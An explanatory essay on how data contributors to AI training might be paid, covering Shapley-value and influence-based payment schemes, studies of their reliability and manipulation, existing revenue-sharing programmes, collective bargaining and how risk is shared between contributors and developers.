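A contributor can also cheat by splitting one data set between several accounts. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. Suppose two people supply two similar items each, and a model trained on one, two, three or four items scores 40, 60, 70 or 75. If the Shapley value is calculated with each person as one player, both earn 37.5. If one of them puts each item in a separate account, that person's total rises to 40 and the other's falls to 35. Lee and colleagues prove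 that adding up the Shapley values of the individual items is the only rule that prevents this while keeping the usual fairness conditions. Under that rule, each item in the example earns 18.75, however many accounts a person uses. The rule doesn't stop copying, because a copy counts as an extra item.

### What researchers have tested

*Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression* (Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, 2019) proposes a payment rule for contributors who each report one data point. The buyer pays in proportion to how much that point reduces the model's error on a test set. If the test set is independent of the contributors, anyone who makes up a report loses money on average. For example, when 80% of reports are honest, a made-up report costs its contributor four times as much as an honest one earns.

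The rule also pays early contributors more. If the buyer starts with 100 random data points, someone who arrives after 100 honest reports earns about an eighth as much as the first contributor. The lower payment matches what the later data is worth to the buyer, but the later contributor has done just as much work. Richardson and colleagues tested the method on generated data and five public data sets covering subjects such as wine quality and air pollution. The models were linear regressions, which fit a straight-line relationship, and the contributors were simulated.

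Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley, their version of the Shapley value for training data, on medical records from UK Biobank. They trained one model to predict breast cancer and another to predict skin cancer, using 1,000 patients for each. Removing the patients whose data had the lowest values improved the predictions, and in separate tests mislabelled examples were among the least valuable. They also valued the data from 22 health centres. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre's data had a clearly negative value, possibly because age predicted the disease well elsewhere but not among its patients. If contributors were paid strictly by influence, Nottingham would owe money for supplying accurate records of unusual patients.

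*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require retraining. At each training step, it estimates how much each example reduced the error on a chosen test set, and it adds up these estimates over the whole run. The faster version barely slows training but values each example separately. A more exact version shares credit among similar examples in the same step but roughly doubles the training time.

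The experiment used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens. Roughly 16% of the training texts had negative values, and a new model trained without them reached the same error in about 25% fewer steps. The values are therefore useful for judging quality, although filtering out bad text requires much less precision than setting someone's pay. The developer also has to choose the test set before training, and that choice affects who gets paid. When the test was a mathematical text, scientific papers' share of the total value was far larger than their share of the training data.

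In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose using Shapley values to split royalties among copyright holders. Each holder's share of the money from an output would depend on how much their data raised the probability that the model would produce it. They tested this with paintings by four artists, logos from four brands, and five kinds of text, using a language model with 410 million parameters for the text. The painter whose style a picture imitated generally got the largest share.

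When a picture had no clear link to any of the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this sensible, but it would split the royalty between four people who contributed almost nothing to the picture. They expect the scheme to work best with a few owners, since small owners' shares would be tiny and noisy. It would therefore suit large publishers better than Mercor's 30,000 contractors.

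### Manipulation by sellers and buyers

Contributors can also make their data look more influential than it is. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this by making small changes to real examples. In the first, the contributor trains imitations of the developer's model and adjusts the data until it gets high influence scores on them. In the second, the contributor only needs to query the developer's current model, and changes examples until that model performs badly on them. This works because attribution methods tend to treat unusual examples as influential. In tests on images and text, the contributor's pay rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times its original level. Both methods assume that most of the training data stays the same from one round of buying to the next.

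Developers can exploit the same tendency to pay less. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, NanoGPT, on 20 out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 as books whose authors were owed money and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. An independent auditor divided each dollar using an attribution method called TRAK. At first the authors got 72 cents. Extra training on their books cut this to 65 cents, because text that a model has learned well produces smaller gradients and looks less influential. When the developer also trained the model to unlearn the free books, the authors' share fell to 26 cents. With another attribution method, LoGra, it fell only to 60 cents.

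The attack that cut the authors' share the most also made the model much worse. The model predicted 48% of the next tokens in unseen passages from the authors' books, down from 68%, although another model could more easily match its writing to a particular book. A commercial developer would probably lose more from the decline than it saved in royalties. A milder version of the attack cut the authors' share to 47 cents, but accuracy still fell to 58%. Independent auditing wouldn't prevent such attacks, because the auditor in the experiment already had the authors' real data and the model the developer was using.

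### What existing schemes pay for

Companies that already share AI revenue with contributors use much simpler measures. Shutterstock, an image library, announced a contributor fund in 2022 and divides it according to how much of each person's work is in the data sets it sells to AI developers. In 2023, Adobe based its first bonus for training its image generator, Firefly, on how many images a contributor had in Adobe's library and how often customers had licensed them in the preceding 12 months. Getty Images pays an amount for each file plus a share based on ordinary licensing revenue.

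These schemes measure volume and popularity, which may have little to do with influence. A photograph of an office handshake might sell well for years, but if the library has thousands like it, removing it would barely change the model.

Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in rural areas to record speech in their own languages, pays them royalties when it resells the data. In 2023 it also paid at least $5 an hour, so contributors earned money even if their data was never resold. Sales are probably a better guide to usefulness than the number of files, because developers wouldn't buy speech data they expected to be useless. But sales don't show which speaker's recordings improved the model.

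Buyers can also lower the price as a contributor supplies more data, to reflect the falling value of each addition, without measuring that value. For the *INCLUDE-2.0* test, Romanou and colleagues offered large contributors a base rate of 70 cents per question for up to 2,000 questions, then $50 for each further 1,000, or five cents per question. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a rule for online platforms that bases creators' pay on a revenue threshold. In the model, the rule increases both high-value human work and the platform's profit.

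In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) prefer to price data by attribution when the training data is available, because they consider it fairer and better grounded in theory. When it isn't available, they think prices based on demand and cost may be more practical. A developer has its training data, but the intermediaries that pay contributors usually can't see the rest of that data or the finished model.

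### Bargaining together

In 2018 Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argued that technology companies treat users' data as free capital and should treat it as labour. Deng and colleagues summarise the hoped-for benefits as better data, more innovation and a fairer division of the gains. Writing rubrics for money is already recognised as work, so for people who do it the argument is mainly about bargaining power.

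Contributors with similar data have little power if they bargain separately. If only A or only B refuses to sell, the developer still has the other's data and loses nothing, so it has no reason to pay either of them much. If they refuse together, the model's score falls from 80 to 10, which gives them 70 points to bargain over. C has 20 points to bargain over either way. The union-like organisations that Daron Acemoglu suggests would therefore help generalists more than people with rare knowledge.

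Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, model a similar problem for authors and artists. Creators decide how much effort to put into their work, and a single AI company sets the price. Even if creators have strong individual property rights and negotiating costs nothing, the AI's output has only half the quality that would be best for society. This is partly because the company has no competitors and partly because creators' work overlaps. Each sale gives the company some of what other creators have to offer, which lowers what it will pay them.

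The model also predicts that such a market will favour homogenised content. Compared with what would be best for society, the quality of conventional creators' work falls slightly, while that of highly original creators' work falls by nearly half. This happens even if the company pays original creators the same price for the same quality. Their work justifies much more effort, so its quality falls further when the price is too low to support that effort.

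Farboodi and colleagues propose a licensing body like those that collect royalties for songwriters. AI companies would pay it a large fixed fee plus a small charge for use, and it would use some of the revenue from popular work to fund a bonus for originality. Most members would lose money on the bonus and might vote to abolish it. The body would also need a way to score originality that people couldn't exploit by being merely odd. Farboodi and colleagues call parts of the analysis, especially this proposal, preliminary. The main results assume a single buyer. In practice, half a dozen companies buy contributors' data in bulk, and competition between them should make the problem less severe.

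### Who should bear the risk?

Contributors on an hourly rate don't lose money if their data turns out to be useless. Payment by influence would shift that risk to them and also expose them to risks from other people's choices. For example, A's Shapley value is 65 if only A and C take part, but it falls to 31.7 if B joins with the same data as A.

The measure would also be noisy. Suppose a physician's rubrics are worth $400 each on average, but the estimate for a single rubric has a standard error of $800, and the errors are independent. Over 25 rubrics, the physician expects $10,000 but has about a one in six chance of getting less than $6,000. A developer that buys 10,000 rubrics on the same terms expects to pay $4 million, with a standard error of only $80,000, or 2%, so it can bear this risk far more easily than the physician can. Contributors also wouldn't find out what their work had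 earned until the developer had trained and tested the model.

Hourly pay protects contributors only while they have work. They bear the risk of unpaid waiting and cancelled projects, and a royalty could give them some income after a project ends. A developer could keep the hourly rate and add a bonus based on the measured effect of a whole batch of data, which is easier to estimate than one person's influence. But sharing a bonus gives each person less incentive to take care. If 40 people share it equally, someone whose extra care adds $1,000 to the bonus gets only $25 of that.
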